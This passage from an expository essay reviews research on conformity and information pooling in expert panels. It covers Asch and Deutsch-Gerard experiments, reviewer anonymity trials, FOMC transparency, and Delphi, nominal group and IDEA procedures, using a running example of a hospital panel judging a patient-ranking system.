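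If the experts speak from junior to senior, A and B speak first and both favor approval, which raises the odds to 3 to 1. C would now favor approval whatever C's own evidence showed, because even unfavorable evidence would leave the odds at 27 to 25. Listeners therefore ignore C's opinion. D then speaks against the system, the odds fall to 3 to 5, and the panel wrongly rejects it. If D speaks before C instead, the odds are already 3 to 5, so listeners take C's opinion into account and the odds rise to 5 to 3.

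Putting the most senior expert first does no better here. Once D has spoken, none of the others will disagree, so the panel gets only one person's evidence. With five experts of nearly equal ability, no order works reliably. If the first two agree, the other three repeat their answer, even if all three have evidence against it. Ottaviani and Sørensen also show that replacing a member with a better-informed one can make the panel's decision worse, because others may repeat her opinion instead of sharing evidence the panel needed.

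A simultaneous vote avoids all this when the odds start even, since each expert then reports honestly. It can fail when the panel already leans one way. Suppose everyone is initially 70 percent sure that the system is safe, A is right 65 percent of the time and B 80 percent. In a simultaneous vote with names attached, A calls the system safe whatever his evidence, because unfavorable evidence would not change his mind. If B speaks first and calls it unsafe, the odds that it is safe fall to 7 to 12. A can now report honestly, and favorable evidence from him would raise the odds to 13 to 12, which would change the decision to safe. *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, a thesis on panels of two experts with similar motives, likewise finds that it is generally better for the senior expert to speak first.

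For panels that start with a strong leaning, Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest letting a few members speak openly, then switching to a simultaneous vote once opinion is nearly balanced. This would be hard for a chair, who would need to know how reliable each member is and how far opinion has moved. The model also assumes that experts can only say yes or no, without giving reasons. In a real court, a junior judge who points to a precedent that everyone else missed may persuade the others no matter when she speaks.

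Rank is also a poor guide to who knows most about a particular case. The model orders experts by the quality of their evidence, while courts use seniority. A specialist who joined the panel last week may be its most junior member but also the one whose opinion keeps the others from voicing theirs.

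## Does anonymity reduce conformity, and what does it cost?

A panel that can't predict whose opinion will silence the others can try hiding who holds which opinion. But people use "anonymous" for several arrangements. With a sealed ballot, members don't see each other's answers, at least until everyone has voted. In the Delphi method, members answer a series of questionnaires and, between rounds, see a summary of the replies without names. Some committees vote openly among themselves but never tell the public who voted which way.

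Each arrangement hides a member's opinion from different people, so it helps only if those are the people she fears. A reviewer who is afraid of the chair isn't helped by hiding opinions only from the public, nor is one who is afraid of the newspapers helped by a sealed ballot that will be published under her name the next morning.

### Answering aloud and answering on paper

The psychologist Solomon Asch (1955) described the best-known experiments on conformity in *Opinions and Social Pressure*. Seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one of them were working for Asch, and the real subject answered next to last. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer. People judging alone made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time, but the 123 subjects gave wrong answers 36.8 percent of the time when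 the group was against them. About a quarter of the subjects never gave in, while some gave in nearly every time.

Asch interviewed the subjects afterwards. Some had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others were right. Some hadn't wanted to spoil his results, and some took their disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide. Many went along even though they suspected that the others were "sheep" following the first person to answer.

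When another person in the room gave correct answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. Errors also fell, to 9 percent, when one of Asch's helpers chose a line that was even further off than the group's choice. Over six rounds with a truthful partner, 18 of 27 subjects never gave in. When the partner then joined the majority, subjects gave in about as often as those who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when the partner instead left the room for an appointment.

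This is a reason to seal a panel's first vote even if discussion follows. In the hospital story, four of the seven reviewers leaned toward rejection, but each who spoke had heard only approvals. Opening the slips would have shown each of the four that three others leaned the same way.

In another version of the experiment in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) had the subject answer privately. The subject arrived late, and the experimenter asked him to write down his answers while the others answered aloud. Errors fell to 12.5 percent, about a third of the usual rate, and nobody followed the group when its answer was furthest from the truth. Only 14 people took part, but the drop is large.

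Answering privately did not entirely remove the effect, perhaps because the privacy was incomplete. All but one of the subjects assumed that the experimenter would compare their written answers with the group's. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* also raises a problem with comparing public and private answers in experiments of this kind. Only the subject answers privately, which may make him feel less like a member of the group, so secrecy may not be the only reason he resists it.

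### Two reasons to agree

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard gave psychologists their standard terms for what Asch's subjects had described. Informational influence is accepting what others say as evidence about reality, and normative influence is conforming to what others expect. Anonymity should weaken normative influence, since nobody can disapprove of a member for an answer they can't trace. It doesn't reduce informational influence if the member has already heard what the others think.

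Deutsch and Gerard tested whether anonymity reduces conformity by giving 101 students Asch's line-judging task. Some students sat with three of the experimenters' helpers and answered aloud. Others sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, and lights showed them what they believed were the other participants' answers. Deutsch and Gerard expected these students to realize that the others could see an answer but not who had given it. Some students in both settings also wrote down their own answer before learning anyone else's. The group was wrong on 24 rounds, and the table gives the average number of errors per student in the group's direction.

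| | Face to face | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing first | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Wrote answers on an erasable pad | not tested | 3.9 |
| Wrote answers on unsigned paper they later threw away | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Wrote answers on paper, signed it and handed it in | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Wrote nothing, but shared a prize with the group | not tested | 12.5 |

Anonymity alone reduced errors by only about a sixth. This probably understates its potential effect, because many students hadn't realized that their answers were anonymous. But writing an answer down first reduced errors by about three quarters, even face to face. Deutsch and Gerard thought that students felt pressure to stand by what they had written. The erasable pad worked less well, perhaps because students knew that nobody would see what they wrote on it.

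When Deutsch and Gerard promised theater tickets to the most accurate groups, students made more than twice as many errors, although they were still anonymous. Nearly half of these students said without prompting that they had felt an obligation to the others, so hiding names does not stop a member from feeling loyal to the panel. When Hung and Plott rewarded everyone for a correct majority, participants instead revealed more of their own evidence. The results may differ because one person's mistake seldom changes a majority, whereas each mistake in Deutsch and Gerard's contest counted against the whole group.

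All these experiments make conformity look worse than it is, because the experimenters made the group wrong whenever it disagreed with the subject. On a real panel, when all of someone's colleagues disagree with them, the colleagues are often right. A reviewer who has signed a verdict may then resist a good argument as firmly as Deutsch and Gerard's students resisted the group's wrong answers.

### How general are these results?

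Asch measured a conformity rate of 36.8 percent, but the rate varies by country and over time. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants, all using Asch's line task. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it tended to be higher in countries where people put the goals of their family or group ahead of their own.

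Conformity hasn't disappeared, though. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern, using five helpers per group. Subjects followed the group's wrong answer 33 percent of the time. The rate fell to 25 percent when subjects earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Money may not help with harder questions. In an experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues that Franzen and Mader describe, rewards reduced conformity on an easy task but increased it on a difficult one. That makes sense if people who are unsure and want to be right treat others' answers as evidence.

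Franzen and Mader also asked political questions, which have no correct answer. Asked whether Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72 percent of subjects said yes when the helpers had said yes, but only 29 percent did when the helpers had said no. The average gap over five questions was 38 percentage points. Panels may therefore face as much pressure on questions that are partly about values, such as whether a missed stroke is a tolerable risk, as on questions of fact. But the subjects answered aloud, so we can't tell how many had changed their minds.

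The evidence that private answers reduce conformity is thinner than Asch's experiment suggests. In *Group Size and Conformity*, Bond (2005) analyzed 125 experiments with the line task, but only 15 used private answers. He found that the effect of a larger majority depended on whether people answered publicly and whether they sat face to face. His fitted equation implies that people in face-to-face groups conformed less when answering privately only if the majority had at least seven members. For smaller majorities, it implies that they conformed more in private. That is hard to explain and may reflect the small number of private experiments, which also differed in other ways.

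### Reviewers who didn't know each other's names

Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, ran a better test of hiding names among experts at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. As at ICML, reviewers first scored each paper alone and then discussed it online. The researchers randomly divided the papers and reviewers into two groups. Reviewers in one group could see the names of the others reviewing the same paper, while those in the other group could not.

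Anonymous reviewers posted slightly more than named ones, averaging 0.53 posts per paper compared with 0.46 (*P* = 0.051). Nearly all of the difference came from senior reviewers, who averaged 0.49 posts when anonymous and 0.40 when named. Junior reviewers posted about equally often in both groups. Rastogi and colleagues had no explanation for this contrast between senior and junior reviewers. Senior researchers, like junior ones, may have reasons to avoid arguing under their own names, such as having to work with the same people for years.

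The more important result comes from papers with at least one senior reviewer (a professor or professional researcher) and one junior reviewer (a graduate student or postdoc). For each paper, the researchers checked whose initial score was closest to the final decision, meaning the highest score if the paper was accepted and the lowest if it was rejected.

| Closest to the final decision | Names hidden | Names shown |
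|---|---|---|
| Only senior reviewers | 96 of 242 papers (40%) | 122 of 242 papers (50%) |
| Only junior reviewers | 70 of 242 papers (29%) | 60 of 242 papers (25%) |

Chance would produce a difference this large about 4 percent of the time. Some of the difference may be because the group with visible names happened to include more senior reviewers (181 of 289, compared with 169 of 289). The meta-reviewer who oversaw each discussion could see everyone's name in both groups, so if names made the difference, they probably did so by changing how the reviewers treated each other.

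Rastogi and colleagues call the extra influence of senior reviewers undue. They may be right, but experienced reviewers may also be better judges, and nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance. Hiding names stops reviewers from deferring to rank, but it also removes any useful information that rank provides.

Hiding names did not make reviewers ruder. A language model rated the politeness of their posts on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.73 with names hidden and 3.71 with names shown. But reviewers knew that meta-reviewers and conference organizers could still identify them, which may have kept them civil. In a survey with 132 responses, anonymous reviewers reported feeling no more comfortable expressing their opinions than named reviewers did.

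### What secrecy costs

The strongest reason to record names is that panel members have power over other people. If a committee recommends a dangerous drug and nobody knows who voted for it, nobody can ask those members to explain themselves or check whether they had a financial interest. After *The New York Times* reported on the Vioxx committee's financial ties, readers could ask how the members with those ties had voted. If the ballot had been secret, readers could only have suspected the committee as a whole.

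Names also help people interpret an opinion. If six reviewers approve a system that ranks emergency patients and the only stroke specialist rejects it, a hospital should want to know that the specialist cast the dissenting vote. The FDA refused secret ballots for this reason. Some reviewers surveyed by Rastogi and colleagues similarly said that, during discussions, they understood a review better when they knew the writer's background. Others thought reviewers worked harder when colleagues would know who had written a good review.

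Secrecy also makes it harder for members to give reasons. A member who explains a secret vote usually reveals it, and on a small panel, even an unsigned comment about strokes in older patients may show who wrote it. If members stay silent to protect the secret, the panel can't learn that a yes vote applied only to short-term use, or that a member voted no because she had misread a table.

But letting reviewers see each other's names can also enable misconduct. Of the 167 people who answered a survey question about it, 12 said they had experienced dishonest behavior because reviewers knew each other's identities. Some said a paper's authors had learned the reviewers' names and then pressed for a favorable review. Hiding names doesn't always work either, because well-known researchers sometimes reveal who they are to sway an anonymous discussion.

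### When the Federal Reserve's discussions became public

In 1993, the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, agreed to publish full transcripts of its meetings with a five-year delay. Staff had kept transcripts of earlier meetings without most members knowing, so economists can compare how members spoke before and after they expected outsiders to read their words.

A member who knows that her words will be published and judged may prepare better, an effect economists call discipline. She may also avoid saying anything that could make her look foolish or at odds with the group, which is conformity. Alan Greenspan, the chair at the time, worried that publication would stifle discussion.

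Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, modeled committee members who care about their careers and tested the model on records of what members said. After 1993, members were less willing to voice disagreement with the chair's proposals. They may still have disagreed just as much, because members who want to look united in the transcript can argue beforehand in private, where the public can't see the debate.

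Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to analyze the topics and wording of the transcripts. To separate the effect of publication from other changes around 1993, they compared newer members with experienced ones, since newer members are still building their reputations and should react more strongly. They found evidence of both discipline and conformity, and their measures of members' influence on the discussion suggested that discipline was the stronger effect.

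The two papers are compatible, because members can arrive better prepared and still be more reluctant to contradict the chair. But measuring influence on a conversation can't show whether the committee chose better interest rates. The change applied only to the discussion, since the public already knew how members voted. A panel that publishes its votes but not its discussions may therefore avoid some of this conformity but also weaken its members' incentives to prepare.

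### Sealed votes that become public

A panel can seal its votes until everyone has committed, then publish them with names and reasons. In the hospital story, the third reviewer could then infer nothing from the two earlier approvals, and nobody could show disapproval in time to change her vote. The hospital could still see how the stroke specialist voted and ask her why. Preventing copying requires secrecy for only a few minutes, and accountability requires names only afterwards, so a panel can have both with fairly few drawbacks. Some of the reviewers surveyed by Rastogi and colleagues similarly proposed hiding names until a discussion ends.

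The compromise does little to reduce a member's concern for her reputation. If everyone expects approval, a cautious member may approve regardless of her evidence, like the less expert member in Ottaviani and Sørensen's simultaneous vote. Publication can instead make her afraid to approve a system that might later harm someone.

A secret vote also can't undo what members heard during the discussion. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) estimates that the chair's preferred change in interest rates passes almost one for one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. Deference may not explain all of this, since some chairs may choose positions they expect the others to accept. Still, a member who already knows what the chair wants learns little more from seeing the chair's vote, so hiding that vote does little to protect her from the chair's influence.

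Delaying publication by a few weeks probably wouldn't do much to reduce outside pressure on a panel. The Federal Reserve's transcripts came out five years after each meeting, and members still became more guarded.

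## What do procedures that start with private writing achieve?

Members may already know what the chair wants by the time they cast a secret ballot, so several meeting procedures have them write alone before anyone speaks. Writing first helped students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment resist a group that was wrong, but a panel also has to share what its members wrote, discuss it and reach a decision, and conformity can return at any of these stages. In experiments, people who work alone first produce many more ideas than people who talk from the start. It is less clear whether their judgments are also more accurate.

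### The nominal group technique, step by step

André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven designed the nominal group technique in the early 1970s to help groups come up with ideas and choose among them. Psychologists use "nominal group" for people who work alone and whose answers a researcher combines afterwards. In the technique, members work alone at the start and end but talk in between. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) describes four steps.

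Members first spend up to twenty minutes silently writing down ideas in answer to a question. Because nobody has spoken yet, members can't follow an earlier speaker or anchor on the first opinion. The wording of the question or a staff memo can still influence everyone.

The members then take turns reading out one idea at a time until nobody has any left. The facilitator writes each idea on a board word for word, and nobody comments. This keeps a talkative member from taking over, and a junior member doesn't have to defend an idea against the chair before it reaches the board. But everyone can see whose idea it is, so a member who fears looking foolish may still leave something out.

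Next, members discuss the ideas to make sure they understand them, and merge any that overlap. The technique offers the least protection at this step, because people can reveal which ideas they favor while explaining what they mean. *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity* (Burton, 1987) reported that even slight negativity could significantly change the final vote. Organizers usually choose members of similar status for each group, since people with less power may not want to contradict those with more.

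Finally, each member privately ranks the best ideas, often giving five points to the most important and one to the fifth, and the facilitator adds up the points. Members can't copy each other's rankings or punish a colleague for one, but whatever they came to believe during the discussion, right or wrong, still affects their rankings. *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques* (Boje and Murnighan, 1978) describes a version in which groups alternate between votes and short discussions until they have a clear favorite. Repeated voting weakens the protection further, because after the first count everyone knows what the majority prefers.

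### An example with five members

Suppose five people must decide what a hospital should require before it uses a system that ranks emergency patients. The chair thinks the system is too slow. In an ordinary meeting, she might say so first, and the panel might then spend most of an hour discussing its speed.

Instead, everyone writes silently for ten minutes. Three people write about missed strokes in older patients, and the panel later merges these into one requirement. Only the nurse writes that staff should be able to override the system. During the clarification step, she explains that the software locks each patient's rank for fifteen minutes, which none of the others knew. The members then privately rank the five requirements on the board.

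| Requirement | Chair | Nurse | Stroke specialist | Statistician | IT manager | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New test on older patients | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| Staff can override the ranking | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 19 |
| Record of every ranking | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Faster results | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| More staff training | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The chair's favorite comes fourth. The override, a requirement that only one person thought of, comes within a point of winning. That margin means little, because the override would have come first if the chair had swapped her second and third choices.

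The hospital also can't learn from the ranking whether the system is safe enough to use at all. The members began by writing down ideas, not verdicts, so the panel has no record of who would have approved the system before the discussion. The panel would have to collect those verdicts separately.

### Procedures that record a judgment first

In "estimate, talk, estimate", members each write down an estimate, discuss the question, and then privately write a second estimate. The group's answer is the mean or median of the second estimates. The discussion can influence these estimates, but members can still disagree with the group privately.

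The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed the Delphi method in 1953. Panelists in a Delphi study never meet. McMillan and colleagues describe a typical version in which panelists rate a series of statements, often from 1 to 9, and add comments. The organizer then sends each panelist their own rating, the panel's median and a selection of the comments, and the panelists rate the statements again. Panels usually go through two rounds, which can take a month or more.

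Panelists are anonymous and all answer at once, so nobody speaks first or can defer to a senior colleague. But they learn the median before they answer again, and this can pull their ratings together, as the average did in the Zurich experiment. Unlike the Zurich students, they also see comments, which give them a better reason to change their ratings than other people's ratings do. Still, Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, warn that Delphi may lead to conformity. The organizer also has a lot of influence, since a poor selection of comments misleads the whole panel.

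The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines parts of both procedures. In the version that Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, members first research a question alone, then each give a lower bound, an upper bound, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies between the bounds. A facilitator converts everyone's range to the same level of confidence, usually 80 percent. If a member's best estimate is 20 and she is 50 percent sure that the answer lies between 10 and 30, the facilitator multiplies the distance from 20 to each bound by 80/50, which gives an 80 percent range of 4 to 36.

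Members see each other's ranges without names, discuss their reasons, and privately estimate again. The facilitator averages the final answers, so the panel gets a result even if members disagree, and nobody has to give in to end the meeting. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes using the protocol to predict which social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work.

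### More ideas

Much of the older evidence for private writing comes from research on brainstorming. Alex Osborn, who popularized the method, claimed in 1957 that the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Researchers tested this by combining the lists of people who had worked alone, counting duplicates once, and comparing the total with that of a real group of the same size. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. The people working alone produced more ideas in 18 of them. There was no difference in the other four, which all used groups of two.

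Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find out why. They tested whether group members made less effort because others would do the work. Students did produce more ideas when they expected to be assessed individually, but this explained only a small part of the gap. The experiments also tested whether fear of criticism reduced the number of ideas. Students working alone produced about 26 ideas per topic when they expected judges or other students to evaluate them, compared with 46 when they did not. But adding the same threat to both group and individual sessions did not significantly shrink the gap between them.

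The last experiment tested whether the problem was having to wait for a turn. Sixty students, in groups of four, had fifteen minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment in Germany. Some groups sat together. In others, each student sat in a separate room, where lights showed when another member was speaking, and some of these students could speak only when nobody else was.

| How the four students worked | Average number of different ideas |
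|---|---|
| Together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, could hear each other | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, could not hear each other | 46 |
| Separate rooms, told to ignore the lights | 103 |
| Separate rooms, no lights | 106 |

Students who had to wait to speak produced about half as many ideas, even when they couldn't hear each other. Diehl and Stroebe call this production blocking. The difference is very large, though each row had only three sets of students. The students who sat together talked for only 73 percent of the time, so they hadn't run out of time. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx proposed in *Production blocking and idea generation* that a delay between having an idea and saying it interferes with thinking of the next one.

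Production blocking, in which people lose ideas while waiting to speak, is distinct from conformity because it would happen even in a group whose members weren't afraid to speak up. A longer list of ideas after silent writing is useful, but it isn't evidence that members have become more independent.

A longer list of ideas doesn't mean better ideas on average. In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, four students working alone produced an average of 9.5 good ideas between them, while four working together produced 2.5. On average, ideas from the two conditions were about equally original and practical. Private work produced more good ideas because it produced more ideas, both good and bad, and a panel would still have to sort through them.

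Van de Ven and Delbecq's 1974 comparison of ordinary, nominal and Delphi groups was also about generating ideas. Each group wrote a job description for dormitory counselors. According to Boje and Murnighan, the Delphi groups' descriptions were much richer than those of ordinary discussion groups, and the nominal and Delphi groups produced similar numbers of ideas. Members of the nominal groups were the most satisfied. Because a job description has no correct answer, the experiment can't show which procedure makes judgments more accurate.

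### More accurate estimates?

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi did better than averaging separate answers in twelve studies, worse in two and about the same in two. It did better than ordinary discussion five times, worse once and about the same twice. It had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

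These counts favor Delphi but don't show how much better it was. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, also point out that two of the studies comparing Delphi with discussion did not measure accuracy on numerical questions. Without them, Delphi has three wins, one loss and two ties against discussion.

The evidence on "estimate, talk, estimate" is similarly mixed. In 1973, David Gustafson and colleagues asked people to judge how likely it was that someone of a given height or weight was a man or a woman. Graefe and Armstrong report that people answered more accurately when they talked between two private estimates than when they used ordinary discussion or Delphi. But in a 1981 experiment by Gregory Fischer, the procedures did about equally well.

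Boje and Murnighan gave 324 students two of Gustafson's problems and two almanac questions, such as the diameter of Jupiter. The students answered each question three times. Between answers, some talked face to face, some exchanged written estimates and reasons, and others reconsidered alone. The average estimates of the students who worked alone were at least as accurate as those of either kind of group, and significantly more accurate than those of the groups that talked. Groups of eleven did no better than groups of three. Students in every condition grew more confident, including those in groups whose estimates were getting worse.

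Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, also found that discussion could make people too sure of themselves. Ten groups of four, mostly graduate students, estimated probabilities under five procedures, including Delphi, the nominal group technique and no contact. A simple average of the estimates made without contact was generally as good as the estimates made after contact. Contact made the probabilities more extreme, but a worse guide to how often people were right. A panel might, for example, become 90 percent sure of answers that are right only 75 percent of the time.

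In Graefe and Armstrong's experiment, 227 students in 44 groups answered ten factual questions, such as what percentage of Americans were 65 or older in 2000. The average error was 5.6 percentage points for Delphi, 5.9 for groups that estimated, talked and estimated again, and 7.2 for ordinary meetings. Prediction markets, in which participants traded bets on the answers, averaged 7.1. The differences between procedures were not statistically significant, but Delphi was the only one that significantly improved on averaging the members' first estimates.

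The design of Graefe and Armstrong's experiment may have hidden some of the benefit of private writing. The students had no bosses present, so there may have been little conformity to prevent. They also drew on much the same general knowledge, whereas members of a real panel may each know facts that the others need. In the groups that estimated twice, members agreed on a joint answer before writing their second estimates, which probably made those estimates less independent. Graefe and Armstrong expect ordinary meetings to do worse in organizations with a hierarchy, but they didn't test this.

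Members' opinions of a procedure are a poor guide to its accuracy. Students in both experiments liked the face-to-face version with private estimates best, but it was the least accurate in Boje and Murnighan's experiment.

### Experts forecasting the Great Barrier Reef

Hemming and colleagues tested the IDEA protocol on a problem closer to a real panel's work. They recruited 76 people, mostly with a background in ecology, and randomly divided them into eight groups. The participants forecast 14 quantities for the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish. They communicated by email, and 58 completed the second round. The researchers could later check the forecasts for 13 of the 14 quantities.

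Averaging seems to have improved accuracy more than discussion did. On the researchers' error scale, where zero is perfect, the median individual scored 0.042 in the first round and the median group scored 0.032. After discussion, the median group scored 0.027. The groups' 80 percent ranges contained the truth 69 percent of the time before discussion and 77 percent afterwards, so the groups also became better at judging their own uncertainty.

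Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. But when a group's average changed, it moved closer to the truth only 52 percent of the time. Six of the eight groups still improved slightly overall.

Some of the larger corrections came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant had estimated 60 starfish per survey tow, apparently confusing the number with a percentage of coral cover, and corrected this to 0.6 during the discussion. The true figure was 0.14. In a group of ten, that mistake would have added about six starfish to the average. A panel that collects private answers but never discusses them might not notice that a member has misunderstood the question.

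Hemming and colleagues found little sign of conformity. The typical participant changed only three of 13 best estimates, perhaps because people tend to stick to what they have already written. The study had no comparison group that simply answered twice, so answering a second time may itself explain some of the improvement. In Becker's network experiment, people who revised alone improved only a little, but they answered quite different questions.

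In the same study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and combining the judgments of all 58 people who finished worked no better than combining those of a typical group of five to nine. A panel may therefore gain more from recruiting a few varied members than from searching for the best expert or inviting as many people as possible.

### Independent assessments before the meeting

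In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein advise organizations to collect independent assessments before a group discusses a decision. They also recommend dividing a large decision into parts, assessing each separately, and using "estimate, talk, estimate" when the group meets. For the hospital, each reviewer might score the system's accuracy, its effect on older patients and its ease of use before the meeting, and decide whether to approve it only after the panel has discussed all three.

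Most of their evidence is about individual parts of this procedure. Averaging independent judgments reduces random variation by a known amount, 55 percent for five equally variable judges whose errors are unrelated. They also cite the Zurich experiment and other work on social influence, and research showing that structured job interviews predict performance better than informal ones. They illustrate the full procedure with an invented company deciding whether to buy a competitor. The example makes the advice easy to follow, but it doesn't show that panels using the whole procedure make better decisions than panels that average their members' first assessments and skip the meeting.

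## When does discussion beat pooled private judgments?

A panel can safely skip its meeting only if its members already know enough to judge well. But organizations often set up panels because the members know different things. If no member has enough of the facts, they can all judge carefully and independently and still choose the wrong option.

### Facts that only one member knows

Psychologists call a decision a hidden profile if a group can find the best answer only by pooling facts that each member alone knows. Suppose three reviewers must choose between two systems, A and B, for ranking emergency patients, and eleven equally important facts bear on the choice.

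| | Known to all three | Only the nurse knows | Only the stroke specialist knows | Only the statistician knows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that favor A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Facts that favor B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

Three reviewers each know all four facts that favor A but only three of the seven that favor B. If they vote on what they know, A wins 3 to 0, although the full set of facts favors B. The numbers come from an example in Stasser and Titus (1985), *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, with the labels reversed.

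A secret ballot doesn't help, since nobody is copying anyone. More reviewers wouldn't help either if each new one knew the five shared facts and only two others that favor B. Giving confident members more weight can also fail, as *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* shows with an example. Three jurors all know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different exonerating one. All three lean toward a guilty verdict, so weighting their votes changes nothing. If they discussed all five facts, they would see that three favor the suspect and two don't.

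The hospital's vote goes wrong because it counts the shared facts three times. The facts each reviewer knows favor A by one, so the three reviewers' margins add up to a lead of three for A. The shared facts alone favor A by three, so removing the two extra counts subtracts six and correctly leaves B ahead by three. But to make this correction, a chair would have to find out which facts everyone knows, and it would be simpler to ask the reviewers for the other facts.

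### Groups often leave out the facts that matter

Groups could solve a hidden profile through discussion, but in experiments they usually don't. Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight good points, and the others had four each. When every student read all the information about the candidates, 83 percent of the 18 groups chose the best one.

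In another 38 groups, each student read about only two of the best candidate's eight good points but all four of his bad ones. Together, the members of each group still had all the information, and the researchers had told them that their descriptions might differ. Before the discussion, 23 percent of these students preferred the best candidate. Only 18 percent of the groups chose him, so talking did not seem to help. In the groups where most members initially preferred the same weaker candidate, support for that candidate rose from 61 to 75 percent.

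Part of the reason is probability. Suppose each hospital reviewer has a 40 percent chance of mentioning each fact she knows. A fact that only one reviewer knows then has a 40 percent chance of coming up, but a fact that all three know has a 78 percent chance. On average, about three facts in favor of each system will come up, so B's lead disappears. Stasser and Titus argue that people also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, which would put A ahead.

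Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts that all their members knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod covered 65 studies of hidden profiles. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, it found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were scattered among members than when everyone had all of them. This is strong evidence that groups are bad at pooling facts, but not that they should vote without talking, because groups that start with all the facts have a much easier problem. To test whether discussion helps, we would have to compare it with a vote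 by the same people before any discussion, and in a hidden profile most of them start out wrong.

### The cost of an early opinion

Even a complete exchange of facts may not be enough if members have already formed an opinion. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave participants some of the facts about several job candidates, then had them read an invented discussion that included all the facts. Few of those whose first facts had been misleading chose the best candidate. They judged facts supporting their first choice to be better than facts contradicting it.

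This bias need not be deliberate. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, suggest that people readily accept facts that fit their opinion but look more closely at facts that don't, and so find more faults in them.

Faulmüller and colleagues then tested people without discussion. Students had to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship, using three one-page lists of facts. Each list on its own made a weaker candidate look best.

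| Procedure | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| One person read one list, noted a preference, then read the other two | 4 of 16 people (25%) |
| One person read all three lists before choosing | 14 of 18 people (78%) |
| One person read a single list of all the facts | 13 of 15 people (87%) |
| Three people each read one list, noted a preference, then talked | 1 of 15 groups (7%) |

The people in the first two rows eventually read the same lists. The samples are small, but those who had formed a preference after the first list did much worse.

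Faulmüller and colleagues also used the 25 percent figure to estimate how often groups of three would succeed if every member learned all the facts. If one member with the right answer could always persuade the other two, 58 percent of groups would succeed. If groups followed the majority, 16 percent would, which is not significantly different from the 7 percent of real groups that succeeded. Early opinions could therefore explain much of the groups' failure, even if nobody had withheld any facts.

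### Private opinions and announced ones

These results suggest a problem with asking panel members to write down a verdict before they talk. The students noted their preferences privately and could change them, but most still stuck with the wrong candidate.

However, the experiment can't separate the effect of writing an opinion down from the effect of having one. The students who received all three lists at once had no reason to form an opinion on the first list alone. A reviewer who has studied her file for a week will probably have an opinion whether or not anyone asks for it, so writing it down may do little further harm. How firmly she commits herself may also matter. Deutsch and Gerard's students held to their answers less when they had written them on an erasable pad than on paper.

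Announcing an opinion also affects the people who hear it. In *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) gave some participants invented information about what the rest of their group preferred. These participants were less likely to find the best option than those who weren't told any preferences, because they paid less attention to the facts that followed. This happened even when they heard that another member favored the best option.

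Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found the same effect in 60 groups of three students who met face to face. Groups that began by exchanging preferences did far worse than groups that didn't, as Jarrett (2010) reports in *Don’t start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*. Mojzisch told Jarrett that 90 percent of group discussions start with such an exchange.

A private first judgment therefore seems less harmful than a public one, although these experiments did not compare the two directly. Either may make a member cling to her own opinion, but a public judgment can also distract the other members from the facts.

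This is a reason to be cautious about opening sealed first votes as soon as a meeting starts. Opening them shows doubters that they are not alone, but a chair could keep most of that benefit by opening them after the panel has gone through the facts.

### Disagreement before the discussion

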